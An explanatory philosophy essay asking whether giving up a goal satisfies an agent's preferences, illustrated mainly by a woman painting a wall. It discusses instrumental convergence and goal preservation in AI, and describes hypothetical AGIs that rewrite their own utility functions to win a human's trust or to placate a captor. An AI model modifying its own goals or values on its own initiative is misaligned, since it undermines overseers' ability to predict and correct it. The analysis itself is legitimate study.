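# Whether giving up a goal can satisfy an agent's preferences or only avoids frustrating them

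## What does it mean to satisfy a preference, to frustrate it, or to do neither?

A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Philosophers and economists use preferences to explain what people choose and to judge whether they choose rationally, and some philosophers also use them to say how well a life is going. In most of this work, they take an agent's preferences as given and ask how far the world matches them. But agents gain and lose preferences. Someone who wants to learn the cello may learn it, fail to learn it, or stop wanting to. If she stops wanting to, she hasn't got what she wanted, but she is no longer going without something she wants.

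How to describe that case matters because people can bring it about on purpose. Whether giving up a goal is ever a mistake depends partly on what it does to the preferences behind the goal. Theorists of rationality disagree about this, and so do philosophers who measure well-being by the satisfaction of preferences. The question also arises in AI safety, where many researchers expect a rational machine to protect its goals from change, since keeping a goal makes an agent better at achieving it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals.

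One of their examples is simple enough to carry the definitions. Marian wants a certain wall painted blue, and the job takes two days, say Monday and Tuesday. (The version that a critic retold in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adds a button that would keep her goal in place, which the definitions do not need.)

### Preferences and utility functions

Marian's preference for a blue wall over a bare one compares two things, while her desire for a blue wall concerns only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this comparison to distinguish preferences from evaluations of a single thing, such as "good" or "desired". *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) defines desire in terms of preference: to desire something is to prefer its being so to its not being so, other things equal. On this definition,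 if Marian wants a blue wall, she prefers the wall to be blue rather than not blue when everything else is the same.

An agent's preferences can together form an ordering. Suppose Marian ranks the blue wall first, the bare wall second and a half-painted wall last, because she thinks half-painted walls look terrible. Decision theorists usually require such an ordering to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, she ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C.

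Philosophers dispute both completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a reason to doubt completeness, which is that someone may be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Transitivity has a better-known defence, the money pump. If Marian preferred blue to green, green to yellow and yellow to blue, a paint dealer could charge her a little for each of three swaps and leave her with the colour she started with and less money.

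When an agent has a complete and transitive ordering of finitely many outcomes, a utility function *u* can represent it by assigning each outcome a number, so that *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B) exactly when the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so we could assign Marian's three walls the numbers 2, 1 and 0, or 50, 3 and −8.

Decision theorists use gambles to give meaning to the differences between utilities. Suppose Marian is indifferent between a bare wall for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of a blue wall and a 1/4 chance of a half-painted one. If the half-painted wall has a utility of 0 and the blue wall has a utility of 1, the bare wall must have a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Multiplying all three utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives a new scale (1 for half-painted, 5 for blue and 4 for bare) that fits her preferences equally well.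 The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so a utility of 0 does not mean that an outcome is worthless to her or that she doesn't care about it.

The numbers don't measure pleasure either. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, but the modern theory starts with preferences and uses the numbers only to record them.

### Goals

A goal is an outcome that an agent intends to bring about. A final goal, which AI researchers usually call a terminal goal, is one she pursues for its own sake. Marian might want the wall blue only to please her landlord, but we will assume she wants it blue for its own sake.

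A goal sorts outcomes more coarsely than an ordering does. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) describes a goal as dividing the possible states of the world into those that meet it and those that do not. Marian's goal puts the blue wall on one side and the other two walls on the other, with no ranking between those two. Wellman and Doyle's example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get good bananas or poor ones, quickly or after a long wait, and it may slip on a peel along the way. It could easily prefer some outcomes without bananas to some with them. Reaching a goal can therefore leave an agent worse off by her own ranking, as it would if Marian finished the wall and then fell off the ladder.

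The clause "other things equal" is needed when an agent has more than one goal. Without it, every outcome that meets a goal would rank at least as high as every outcome that doesn't. Suppose Marian wants her wall blue and her gate white. Her goal for the wall would rank a blue wall with an unpainted gate at least as high as a bare wall with a white gate, and her goal for the gate would rank them the other way. She would then have to be indifferent between the two, however much more she cares about the wall. Doyle and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent whose goals are read this way can distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure. The clause removes the problem because the rule then never compares two outcomes that differ in both the wall and the gate.

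Wellman and Doyle point out that adopting a goal usually expresses some commitment to pursuing it as well as a view that it is desirable, though their own theory covers only the desirability. The desire can persist without the commitment, as Marian may still prefer a blue wall long after she has dropped any plan to paint it. It is less clear whether someone can have a goal without any desire behind it. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that this is impossible, because an employee who professes a goal of finishing a report but has no desire to finish it is closer to lying than to having a goal. Southan agreed that this point needed more work. Marian's case avoids the difficulty because on Monday morning she both prefers the wall blue and intends to paint it.

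### Three endings

By Tuesday night Marian's story can have ended in several ways, and three of them matter most.

Suppose a woman wants her wall to be blue. If the wall is blue, her preference is satisfied. If it is only half painted and she still wants it blue, her preference is frustrated. If it is half painted but she has stopped wanting it blue, she no longer has a preference to satisfy or frustrate. She is then in the same position as a neighbour who never thought about the wall.

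*Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) gives the usual philosophical account of satisfaction, in which a desire relates a person to a proposition and is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. Jamie's desire for a Persian rug, for example, is satisfied if Jamie has a Persian rug. The account makes every desire either satisfied or frustrated, but it still allows that third ending, because on Tuesday night Marian has no desire about the wall. If a friend came round and finished the job anyway, the wall would be blue and Marian would still have no preference about it. This fits Southan's summary in the LessWrong discussion, that abandoning a goal "need not satisfy anything" and only avoids dissatisfying anything.

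The three labels describe how things stand at a particular time. On Monday morning Marian wanted the wall to be blue by Tuesday night, and it wasn't. It seems fair to say that what she wanted on Monday didn't happen, even if nobody still wanted it when the deadline came. Calling her preference absent on Tuesday doesn't settle whether that failure counts against what she did on Monday, and much of the dispute over giving up goals is about this question.

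Satisfaction in this sense also differs from feeling satisfied. Suppose Marian leaves town on Monday, still wanting the wall blue, and a friend finishes painting it without telling her. Her preference is satisfied, though she feels nothing. If the friend instead leaves the wall unfinished and tells her it is done, she is pleased, but her preference is frustrated. For this reason, philosophers of well-being distinguish theories that tie welfare to whether a person's wishes come true from theories that tie it to mental states such as happiness. The relief that often comes with giving something up is a mental state. It may be a good reason to give up, but it doesn't satisfy the preference that has gone.

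A desire may not be satisfied just because what the person wants comes true. In *Getting What You Want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) reject the principle that someone who wants a thing has a desire that is satisfied however the thing comes about. For example, Millie wants to drink milk, but drinking spoiled milk would not satisfy her desire. Marian would have a similar complaint if her blue paint peeled off by Wednesday. In her case, it is enough to describe what she wants more fully, as a sound coat of the blue she picked.

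### Abandoning a goal and merely stopping

"She gave up on the wall" can describe quite different events. In the table, Marian's preference is that the wall be blue by Tuesday night.

| What Marian does | The wall on Tuesday night | Does she still want it blue? | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves the goal | Blue | Yes | Satisfied |
| Stops painting, still wanting it blue | Half painted | Yes | Frustrated |
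| Postpones the second day to next week | Half painted | Yes | Frustrated, though a looser wish for a blue wall some day is still open |
| Abandons the goal | Half painted | No | Absent |
| Replaces it with the goal of a white gate | Half painted | No | Absent; the new one about the gate may be satisfied or frustrated |

Stopping work on a goal and abandoning it look the same to an observer, since in both cases Marian puts down her brush and goes indoors. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a friend offering to finish painting the wall for free. If Marian has only stopped, she is delighted, but if she has abandoned the goal, she may still accept, though not because of the colour.

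Ordinary decision theory can account for stopping. Marian may run out of money and prefer paying the rent to buying more paint. She still ranks a blue wall above a half-painted one, other things being equal, but they no longer are, and she acts on her whole preference ordering. Her preference about the wall is frustrated, though she may have been right to let that happen. Abandoning the goal is stranger because she loses the preference along with the intention, which changes the ordering itself.

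Replacing a goal also removes the old preference, but it adds a new one. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagined a machine that measures success in paperclips and can make itself measure success in cakes instead. After the switch, it has no preference about paperclips left to frustrate, but its new preference about cakes can be satisfied or frustrated. An agent that swaps a failing goal for one that is already met therefore ends up with a satisfied preference, which it would not get by only abandoning the failing goal.

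### Two rules that usually agree

"Satisfy your preferences as far as possible" and "do not frustrate them needlessly" sound like the same advice. With a complete ordering that stays put, they are. On the first rule Marian should choose an option that she ranks at least as high as every other option open to her. On the second she may choose any option so long as she prefers no other available option to it. Suppose an option passes the second test. Nothing ranks above it, so, because the ordering is complete, it ranks at least as high as everything else, and it passes the first test too. In the other direction, an option that ranks at least as high as all the rest can have nothing above it. (If the ordering has gaps, the rules can differ. Should Marian be unable to rank finishing the wall against two days with her sister, the first rule selects neither and the second allows both.)

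If an agent's preferences are fixed and each ends up either satisfied or frustrated, satisfying more of them means frustrating fewer. Suppose Marian has ten preferences and nothing she does will change which ten they are. The number satisfied and the number frustrated always add up to ten, so each additional preference satisfied is one fewer frustrated. Weighting the preferences by strength makes no difference, because the total weight is also fixed.

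Marian's actions may also affect what she prefers. Economists have long explained changes in behaviour by preferences that shift with habit and imitation. If one of her options on Monday night is to stop wanting a blue wall, the total number of her preferences is no longer fixed. Considering only the wall, she has one satisfied preference if she finishes it, one frustrated preference if she still wants it but fails, and neither if she abandons the goal. Someone who counts satisfied preferences will rank finishing first and the other two equally, while someone who counts frustrated preferences will rank finishing and abandoning equally and failing last.

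Both counts rank finishing above failing and differ only in where they place abandoning. Its place depends on the value of an absent preference, which Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, held to be equal to that of a satisfied one. Marian's utility function can't be used to settle this, because its zero point is arbitrary and so gives no natural place for "no longer cares". There is also no obvious way to compare her utilities on Monday with her utilities on Tuesday. Decision theorists deny that two people's utilities can be compared without extra assumptions, and comparing one person's utilities before and after a change of preferences looks like much the same problem.

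Marian doesn't have to count anything, though. On Monday she can consult the ordering she has that day, which ranks a blue wall first and a half-painted wall last. Abandoning the goal leaves the wall half-painted, so if she could finish the job instead, she should not abandon it under either rule, however she would feel about the wall by Tuesday. The rules give different verdicts only if she cares about how her preferences fare while she holds them, rather than how the wall turns out. Even Monday's ordering favors finishing only if everything else is equal, and it may not be, since giving up the wall would also leave her Tuesday free.

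## When does giving up one goal serve the agent's other preferences?

Giving up her goal of painting the wall blue would leave Marian's Tuesday free, which matters to her only if she would like to do something else with the day. If she wants to see her sister, who is in town, giving up the goal helps satisfy that preference, though it is about her sister and not the wall. Many everyday reasons for dropping a goal work like this: the person could use the time for something better, she would rather not be someone who wants such a thing, other people will treat her better once she stops, or the wanting itself has become miserable. Giving up could be rational in all of these cases because it helps satisfy some other preference. It is less clear that she has to stop wanting the thing, since Marian could often get the same benefit by not painting the wall while still wishing it were blue.

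### Effort that could go elsewhere

Suppose an agent has two goals, A and B, with weights of 6 and 4 for how much they matter to her. With all her effort, A has a 5% chance of success and B has an 80% chance. Neither has any chance without effort. Working only on A has an expected value of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, while working only on B has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Splitting her effort is also worse than working only on B if each chance rises in proportion to effort. If she spends a share *s* of her effort on A and the rest on B, the total expected value is 0.3*s* + 3.2(1 − *s*) = 3.2 − 2.9*s*, which is highest when *s* is zero.

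So she should work on B, but she doesn't have to stop wanting A, because the calculation uses A's full weight of 6 throughout. If she achieved B and a stranger then gave her A as well, she would have 10 instead of 4, and she would be right to be pleased. By her current weights, switching to B is worth 3.2 whether she still wants A or loses all interest in it.

Losing the desire adds something only if having it costs her something. It might distract her, for example. If wanting A keeps drawing a tenth of her effort back to it, her expected value falls to 2.91, and being rid of the desire would be worth 0.29. (Someone who counts frustrated preferences would see a much larger gain. The expected weight of her frustrated preferences is 6.8 if she switches and still wants A, but only 0.8 if she no longer wants it. But that assumes she should be trying to keep frustration down, rather than to bring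 about what she wants.)

Evidence that people give things up more easily when they have an alternative often shows only that they stop trying. *You have to let go sometimes*, a 2022 review of research on goal disengagement, describes an experiment by Aspinwall and Richter in which people high in optimism and self-mastery quit unsolvable anagrams sooner if another task was available. They may well have still wished they had solved the anagrams.

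People can also be slow to redirect their effort when they should. Science News' *This new year, maybe resolve to quit* describes a 2024 experiment in which players tried to fill a virtual net with octopus, crab or fish, but only one kind at a time. The supply of each changed between rounds, and players could stick with their catch or start again with another. The 23 players with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, were more likely than the 30 without brain damage to drop one kind of seafood once another was clearly better. Here too, nobody had to give up a final goal, because the players wanted a full net and each kind of seafood was only a way to fill it.

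### Wanting not to want

Some preferences are about other preferences. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on these second-order preferences, using the example of an addict who hates his addiction. Lecture notes from MIT (2010) describe this unwilling addict as wanting not to want the drug, though his craving is too strong for him. Losing the craving would satisfy that second-order preference.

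Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with a "wanton", who has no preferences about his own desires. According to course notes from Pomona College, a wanton can still have conflicting desires, such as a craving for the drug and a wish to keep his job, but he doesn't care which wins. Losing the craving would satisfy no second-order preference of his, though it might help him keep the job.

Whether stopping the drug is enough for the unwilling addict depends on what he wants. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move you to act, and calls the latter a second-order volition. Someone might like to feel the urge to give all her money away but think it would be terrible if she did. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) explains that, for Frankfurt, people exercise free will when they bring their will into line with their second-order volitions. If the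 addict wants his desire to refrain to win, he can satisfy that volition by refraining because of that desire, even if he craves the drug for years. If he stops only because the police lock him up, his volition is not satisfied, because his desire to refrain isn't what stopped him. If he wants to be rid of the craving itself, refraining won't satisfy that preference unless the craving also goes away.

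The same goes for someone who wants revenge on a former friend and wishes she didn't. She can satisfy a wish not to act on the desire by doing nothing, but to satisfy her wish not to have it, she must stop wanting revenge.

Someone can deliberately give up a goal without having a second-order preference to be rid of it. An addict might want to lose his craving only because the drug is expensive. If the drug became free, he would be happy to go on wanting it. His preference is to save money, and losing the craving is one way to do that.

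### When others respond to what one wants

Other people often treat us according to what they think we want, so wanting something else can be useful. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this with a game between Alice and an artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities like a person's. Alice moves first and can play Nice or Mean. The machine promises to reward her if she plays Nice, but once she has done so, it gains nothing by keeping the promise. Alice foresees this and plays Mean.

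Suppose Alice's playing Nice is worth 5 to the machine, her playing Mean is worth 0, and giving her the promised reward takes away 2. An agent that Alice trusted to give the reward would end up with 3, but this machine gets 0 because she expects it to keep all 5 and so plays Mean. Now suppose the machine can give itself a new dislike of breaking promises, strong enough to outweigh the 2, and can let Alice see the change. She plays Nice, the machine rewards her, and it ends up with 3 as measured by its old preferences.

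Miller and colleagues think three conditions hold in most cases where such a machine would want to change its utility function. It must expect the change to produce better results by its old utility function, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. A machine powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no such reason to change. Concern for reputation can partly replace a change of utility function, since an agent may keep its word today to get business later. But the ability to change its own preferences makes an agent's reputation less reliable. A machine that cheats Alice could win back trust by changing its preferences afterwards, so it has less to lose by cheating her.

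The machine in Alice's game gains a preference and doesn't have to lose any, but Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a case in which an agent abandons its goal. A machine wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. A more powerful machine captures it, reads its source code and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If the prisoner refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the prisoner obeys, the captor will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The prisoner works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

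Oddly, the machine serves its preference for paperclips by giving that preference up. Before the change, it ranks a mountain of paperclips far above none, and it gets the mountain, though by then it no longer cares about paperclips. Stopping work on paperclips wouldn't have been enough, because the captor can read the machine's goal directly.

The case is a little like Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor sets the prizes according to what it expects an agent to choose, and here too the answer may depend on one's decision theory. Häggström thinks the prisoner should obey according to both causal decision theory, which is based on what an act would cause, and evidential decision theory, which is based on what an act would be evidence for. That conclusion seems not to follow under functional decision theory, whose supporters want agents to be able to make themselves immune to blackmail. A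 captor has less reason to make the threat if it can tell in advance that the prisoner would refuse.

People can't rewrite their source code, but Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes a human case, which he credits to Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. If he takes it, threats will no longer work on him and he won't be able to call the police, so the robber will have less reason to kill anyone. Parfit thinks it would be rational to take the drug.

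The man still loves his children, though, and while drugged he beats them *because* he loves them. The drug leaves his preference in place but breaks its usual connection with what he does. He is protected because the robber can predict how he will act. A safe with a time lock that nobody could open until morning might also have protected him, at least from the demand for the gold. Similarly, Alice's machine wouldn't need a new preference if it could sign a contract with a large enough penalty. Stopping is often not enough in these cases, since other people care about what the agent will do later, but changing one's preferences is only one way to convince them. It is the only way when the other party insists on the change itself, as Häggström's captor does.

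It also doesn't follow that the agent will act rationally afterwards. David Gauthier argued that if it is in our interests to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He hoped to show that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for us. Parfit replied with a case in which two people on a desert island can't deceive each other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other reasonably makes himself disposed to ignore threats, which should end his slavery. Then, in a careless moment, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Refusing would follow from a disposition that was rational to acquire, but it would be suicidal.

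Gauthier revised his view to say that acting on a disposition is rational only if we still have reason to think that acquiring it made our lives go better. Parfit then supposed that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life. On the revised view, it would still be rational for him to die for the coconut, because the disposition had done him more good than harm overall. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be in the man's interests when he acts on it. But then it would be rational to break a promise whenever one could do so secretly and profitably, which Gauthier wanted to deny.

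Parfit seems right about the coconut case. But he judges the man by the man's own interests, which stay the same while his dispositions change. Häggström's machine is different if we judge it only by the goal it has at the time. By that standard, it was rational for the machine to give up its paperclip goal, and it is now just as rational for it to look after ecosystems.

### The cost of wanting in vain

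Someone may also give up a goal because it hurts to want something she can't have. Take the agent with goals A and B again, and suppose B is no longer available and pursuing A is worth 0.3 to her. If the worry and disappointment of wanting A outweigh that value, she does better to lose the desire. She can see this from the preferences she has now, because losing the desire serves her preference not to be miserable.

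Stopping work on A may not help her much if it is the wanting that hurts. But wanting doesn't always hurt. Marian could prefer a blue wall for the rest of her life and hardly think about it. And if a pill could take away the distress and leave the desire, the agent would get her relief without giving up A at all. (Whether it is as good to shrink one's desires to fit the world as to get what one wanted is a separate dispute, about what philosophers call adaptive preferences.)

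Psychologists have studied how people fare after giving up goals they can't reach. Since 2003, Carsten Wrosch and colleagues have distinguished two tendencies, goal disengagement and goal reengagement. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* defines disengagement as the tendency to withdraw both commitment and effort from an unattainable goal, and reengagement as the tendency to find other goals, commit to them and pursue them. Disengagement is close to abandoning a goal, and the two together are close to replacing one. Wrosch's group and others have also argued that people do worse if they stop trying but stay attached to the goal, which would mean that merely stopping doesn't bring relief.

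For the newest meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) collected 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies. Some concerned well-being, such as life satisfaction, and ill-being, such as depressive symptoms. The table gives the average correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Tendency | Well-being | Ill-being |
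|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.025 (−0.088 to 0.039), n = 11,732 | −0.118 (−0.171 to −0.065), n = 18,569 |
| Reengagement | 0.255 (0.199 to 0.322), n = 6,400 | −0.206 (−0.252 to −0.166), n = 12,617 |

People who disengage from goals more easily are slightly less distressed, but they are no happier or more satisfied. Disengagement had correlations of −0.25 with stress, −0.21 with anxiety and −0.14 with depression. Reengagement, which means taking up new goals, is linked to more positive well-being, including a stronger sense of purpose (0.29) and more positive feelings (0.30). It is also linked to less distress, and more strongly than disengagement is.

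These correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.118 accounts for a little over 1% of the variation in ill-being, and one of 0.255 for between 6% and 7% of the variation in well-being. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people found a small positive correlation (0.08) between disengagement and well-being, and a larger one (0.19) for reengagement. Disengagement may also have a downside. Riddell and colleagues found that it was correlated with somewhat more physical and social impairment (0.156), a category that includes burnout, but the confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.312, so the correlation could be close to zero.

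It is hard to tell from these correlations whether giving up a goal makes anyone feel better. People who are already less depressed may find it easier to let go. Optimism could also explain part of the link between reengagement and well-being, since optimists are more likely to take up new goals (a correlation of 0.41) and would probably feel better anyway. About 36% of the studies were longitudinal or experimental, and using only those gave similar correlations of −0.12 between disengagement and ill-being and 0.29 between reengagement and well-being. This helps somewhat, but following people over time doesn't rule out a trait like optimism that affects both how they handle goals and how they feel. The results also varied a great deal between studies, and of the four correlations in the table, all but the one between disengagement and well-being showed signs of publication bias. Riddell and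 colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate overall.

These studies are also hard to use for comparing stopping with ceasing to want. Most of the effect sizes come from a questionnaire, the Goal Adjustment Scale, which treats disengagement as a general tendency to withdraw effort and commitment together. We can't tell from a high score whether a particular desire went away, or whether the person would have felt just as well if she had quit but still wanted the goal.

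New goals don't always help. *Regoaling*, a 2014 paper about parents of seriously ill children, describes the evidence on reengagement, or taking up new goals, as mixed. In some studies it predicted well-being only for people who had trouble letting go of their old goals, and in some cases it was associated with more distress. But *Letting go or giving up?* cites research in which people who let go of unattainable goals without taking up new ones reported feeling lonely and empty.

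These studies measured how people felt, not whether their preferences were satisfied. The results therefore don't show that abandoning a goal only ends a frustration while replacing it brings a new satisfaction.

### When no other preference gains

We can change Marian's case so that none of these reasons applies. Her sister is away and she has no other plans for Tuesday. She has plenty of paint. She quite likes that she wants a blue wall, and wanting it causes her no distress. Nobody will treat her differently if she stops wanting it. On Monday night, with the wall half painted, she stops wanting it blue anyway and never finishes it.

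Giving up the goal serves none of her other preferences, and by Monday's ordering she has ended up with the worst of the three walls when she could easily have had the best. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, even this doesn't violate means-rationality, the requirement to take suitable means to the ends one has.

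## Does giving up an end meet the requirement to take the means to it?

Suppose Marian intends to swim in a race tomorrow. She believes that she must register online to take part, and registration closes in a few minutes, but she doesn't intend to register. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, uses much the same case to illustrate means-end coherence, the usual way of making means-rationality precise. Means-end coherence is the rational requirement that if an agent intends an end (a goal), and believes she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, then she intends that means.

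The requirement applies only if the agent believes that the means is necessary. Someone who gives to a charity by cheque isn't irrational for not also putting cash in its donation box. The agent also has to believe that the means will happen only if she intends it. A dentist may believe that she can't pull a tooth without causing pain, but the pain will come whether or not she intends it. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out, she can intend to pull the tooth without intending the pain. Finally, the agent has to believe that she needs to intend the means now. If registration stayed open for another month, Marian could wait and trust herself to form the intention later.

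Marian either intends to swim or doesn't, either believes she must register or doesn't, and either intends to register or doesn't. Of these eight combinations, the requirement rules out only the one she is in. In four of the other seven, she doesn't intend to swim.

### Two readings

Philosophers disagree about how much of the sentence the phrase "rationality requires" covers. Here *p* stands for "Marian intends to swim and believes she must register to do so", *q* for "Marian intends to register", and R for "rationality requires that".

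- Wide scope: R(if *p*, then *q*)
- Narrow scope: if *p*, then R(*q*)

On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires only that Marian not have the end and the belief without intending to register. On the narrow-scope reading, once she has the end and the belief, rationality requires her to intend to register. The table shows her options.

| What Marian does | Wide scope | Narrow scope |
|---|---|---|
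| Decides to register | Complies | Complies |
| Drops her intention to swim | Complies | The requirement no longer applies to her |
| Stops believing she has to register | Complies | The requirement no longer applies to her |
| Changes nothing | Violates it | Violates it |

The same combination of attitudes violates the requirement on both readings, and Marian stops violating it if she gives up the race. On the wide-scope reading she then satisfies the requirement, while on the narrow-scope reading it no longer applies to her.

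Marian gains nothing by satisfying the requirement through giving up the race. The conditional "if *p*, then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false, so she makes it true just by no longer intending to swim. A neighbour who has never heard of the race complies just as fully. Similarly, someone who promises to bring wine if she comes to dinner doesn't break her promise by staying at home.

The requirement concerns intentions and beliefs, so she can comply by dropping her plan to swim even if she still prefers to be in the race. In that case, her preference will be frustrated tomorrow. If she also loses the preference, there will be nothing to frustrate, but she doesn't have to lose it to comply.

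### Ends that nobody should have

The main argument for the wide-scope reading concerns bad ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival. If we ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend this just because he has this ambition and this belief. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. On the wide-scope reading, he ought to give up the ambition, give up the belief or intend to kill his rival, and it doesn't follow that he ought to intend to kill him.

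The two forms differ logically because we can infer R(*q*) from "if *p*, then R(*q*)" and *p*, but not from R(if *p*, then *q*) and *p* alone. The second inference needs a further principle, which most writers on the subject reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) calls this principle factual detachment.

It doesn't help much to weaken the narrow-scope reading so that the end and the belief give the agent only *some* reason to intend the means. Way objects in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that people often fail to do what they have some reason to do, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. But there is definitely something wrong with someone who intends to ride a rollercoaster, believes she must stand in line for it and doesn't intend to stand in line.

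John Broome, probably the best-known defender of the wide-scope reading, at first took the requirement to be about what we ought to do. Even with wide scope, this leads to trouble if the man who wants to stay in power can't change his ambition or his belief, because he can then comply only by intending to kill his rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains that if we also ought to take any necessary means to what we ought to do, he ought to intend the killing. Some philosophers reject that principle about necessary means. Michael Bratman instead argues that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself with respect to that end.

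Joseph Raz thinks the problem arises even when the man can change his mind. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), he argues that if we have a reason to avoid a combination of attitudes, we have a reason to do whatever would get us out of it. The man would then have a reason to give up power and a reason to intend the killing, though doing either would remove his reason to do the other.

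Broome replied with an example. Suppose you have a reason not to feel hungry this afternoon. You could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but surely, Broome thinks, you have no reason at all to kill yourself. Raz thinks you may have such a reason, and that mentioning it sounds absurd only because it is so weak compared with your reasons to stay alive. Rippon (2011) argues against Raz that someone can have a reason to take the means if she has the end, without having a reason either to take the means or to drop the end.

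These objections all assume that we ought to be coherent, or at least have a reason to be. Broome later gave up that assumption and treated the requirement as a claim about rationality alone. The case of the would-be murderer still seems to favour the wide-scope reading. A defender of narrow scope can say that the requirement lapses when he gives up his ambition, but until then she has to accept that rationality requires him to intend a murder.

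### Dropping the end to avoid the means

On the wide-scope reading, every way of becoming coherent satisfies the requirement equally well. Mark Schroeder objects that some ways are plainly worse than others. His main example is someone who believes she ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it. She could follow her conscience and form the intention, or she could drop the belief because she isn't going to act on it anyway. Both make her coherent, but Schroeder calls the second rationalization and thinks it is a vice.

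Marian's case is similar. Suppose the registration form is long and dull, and she gives up the race because she isn't going to fill it in. Way agrees with Schroeder, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, that there is something irresolute about this. It would be worse if she stopped believing that she had to register just because she didn't feel like registering.

Way answers that coherence is only part of being rational, and that we also have to form and change our attitudes on suitable grounds. Someone can believe what her evidence supports and still be irrational if she believes it out of wishful thinking. Similarly, Marian could drop the race because she has hurt her shoulder or because she can't face the form. She ends up equally coherent either way, but she is irresolute only in the second case. A defender of wide scope can say that she meets the requirement in both cases, but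 that in the second she violates a separate requirement about grounds.

Schroeder had considered a similar reply. He argued that if we add a rule against changing the belief, forming the intention is the only way left to comply with all the rules, which returns us to the narrow-scope reading. The same would be true of a rule against giving up the race. But Way's rule only forbids changing an attitude on bad grounds. Marian can still drop the race for a good reason, and then she has no need to register.

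It is less clear that "I'm not going to register" is a bad ground for giving up the race. On one account that Way considers, a belief is a suitable ground for dropping an attitude only if its truth would be a reason against having that attitude. The fact that I won't visit my father is no evidence that I needn't. But if Marian really isn't going to register, she can't swim in the race, and continuing to intend to will only waste her attention. That looks like a good reason to drop the plan. If she made a mistake, it was probably letting a dull form put her off something she thought worth doing. Once she has done that, giving up the race may be sensible.

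### States and processes

So far the requirement has been about which attitudes Marian has at one time. Requirements of this kind are state requirements, whereas process requirements concern how an agent forms, keeps or drops her attitudes. Wishful thinking shows why we might need process requirements. It may not be irrational to have a certain wish and a certain belief together, but it is irrational to form the belief because of the wish.

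Niko Kolodny argued that requirements can guide our reasoning only if they concern processes. In *State or process requirements?* (2007), he suggests that philosophers thought the difference between wide and narrow scope important because they had processes in mind. For states, the two readings rule out exactly the same thing, as the table shows, but they differ more for processes. Reasoning from "I'm going to swim" and "I must register to swim" to an intention to register is ordinary planning. Reasoning from the lack of an intention to register to giving up the race is a different process, and doing one need not satisfy a requirement to do the other.

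Kolodny thinks some process requirements have narrow scope. This might seem to bring back the problem of the intention to murder, and he accepts that it would if we always had reason to do what rationality requires, but he concludes that we don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains the apparent force of these requirements by what people already believe about their reasons. When we tell Marian she is being irrational, we are pointing out the particular change she should make by her own lights. She should register if she thinks the race is worth swimming, or give it up if she has decided it isn't. Her belief could be mistaken, which is why Kolodny says only that she *seems* to have a reason to be coherent.

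Other philosophers have resisted the move to processes. They point out that evidence guides our reasoning even though it gives us reasons to be in a state, that of believing something.

Even a state requirement works differently if it covers more than one time. Suppose rationality requires that Marian either not intend on Monday to swim or intend on Tuesday to register. If she did intend on Monday to swim, she cannot change that on Tuesday, so she can then comply only by intending to register, even though the requirement was supposed to leave her free to drop the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for a similar requirement, to intend what one believes one ought to do.

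If the requirement covers only a single time, an agent can comply at any moment by dropping the end. The drawback is that people need time to adjust. Someone who has just learned that she must register to achieve her end isn't irrational for taking a minute to form the intention, though she violates the requirement during that minute.

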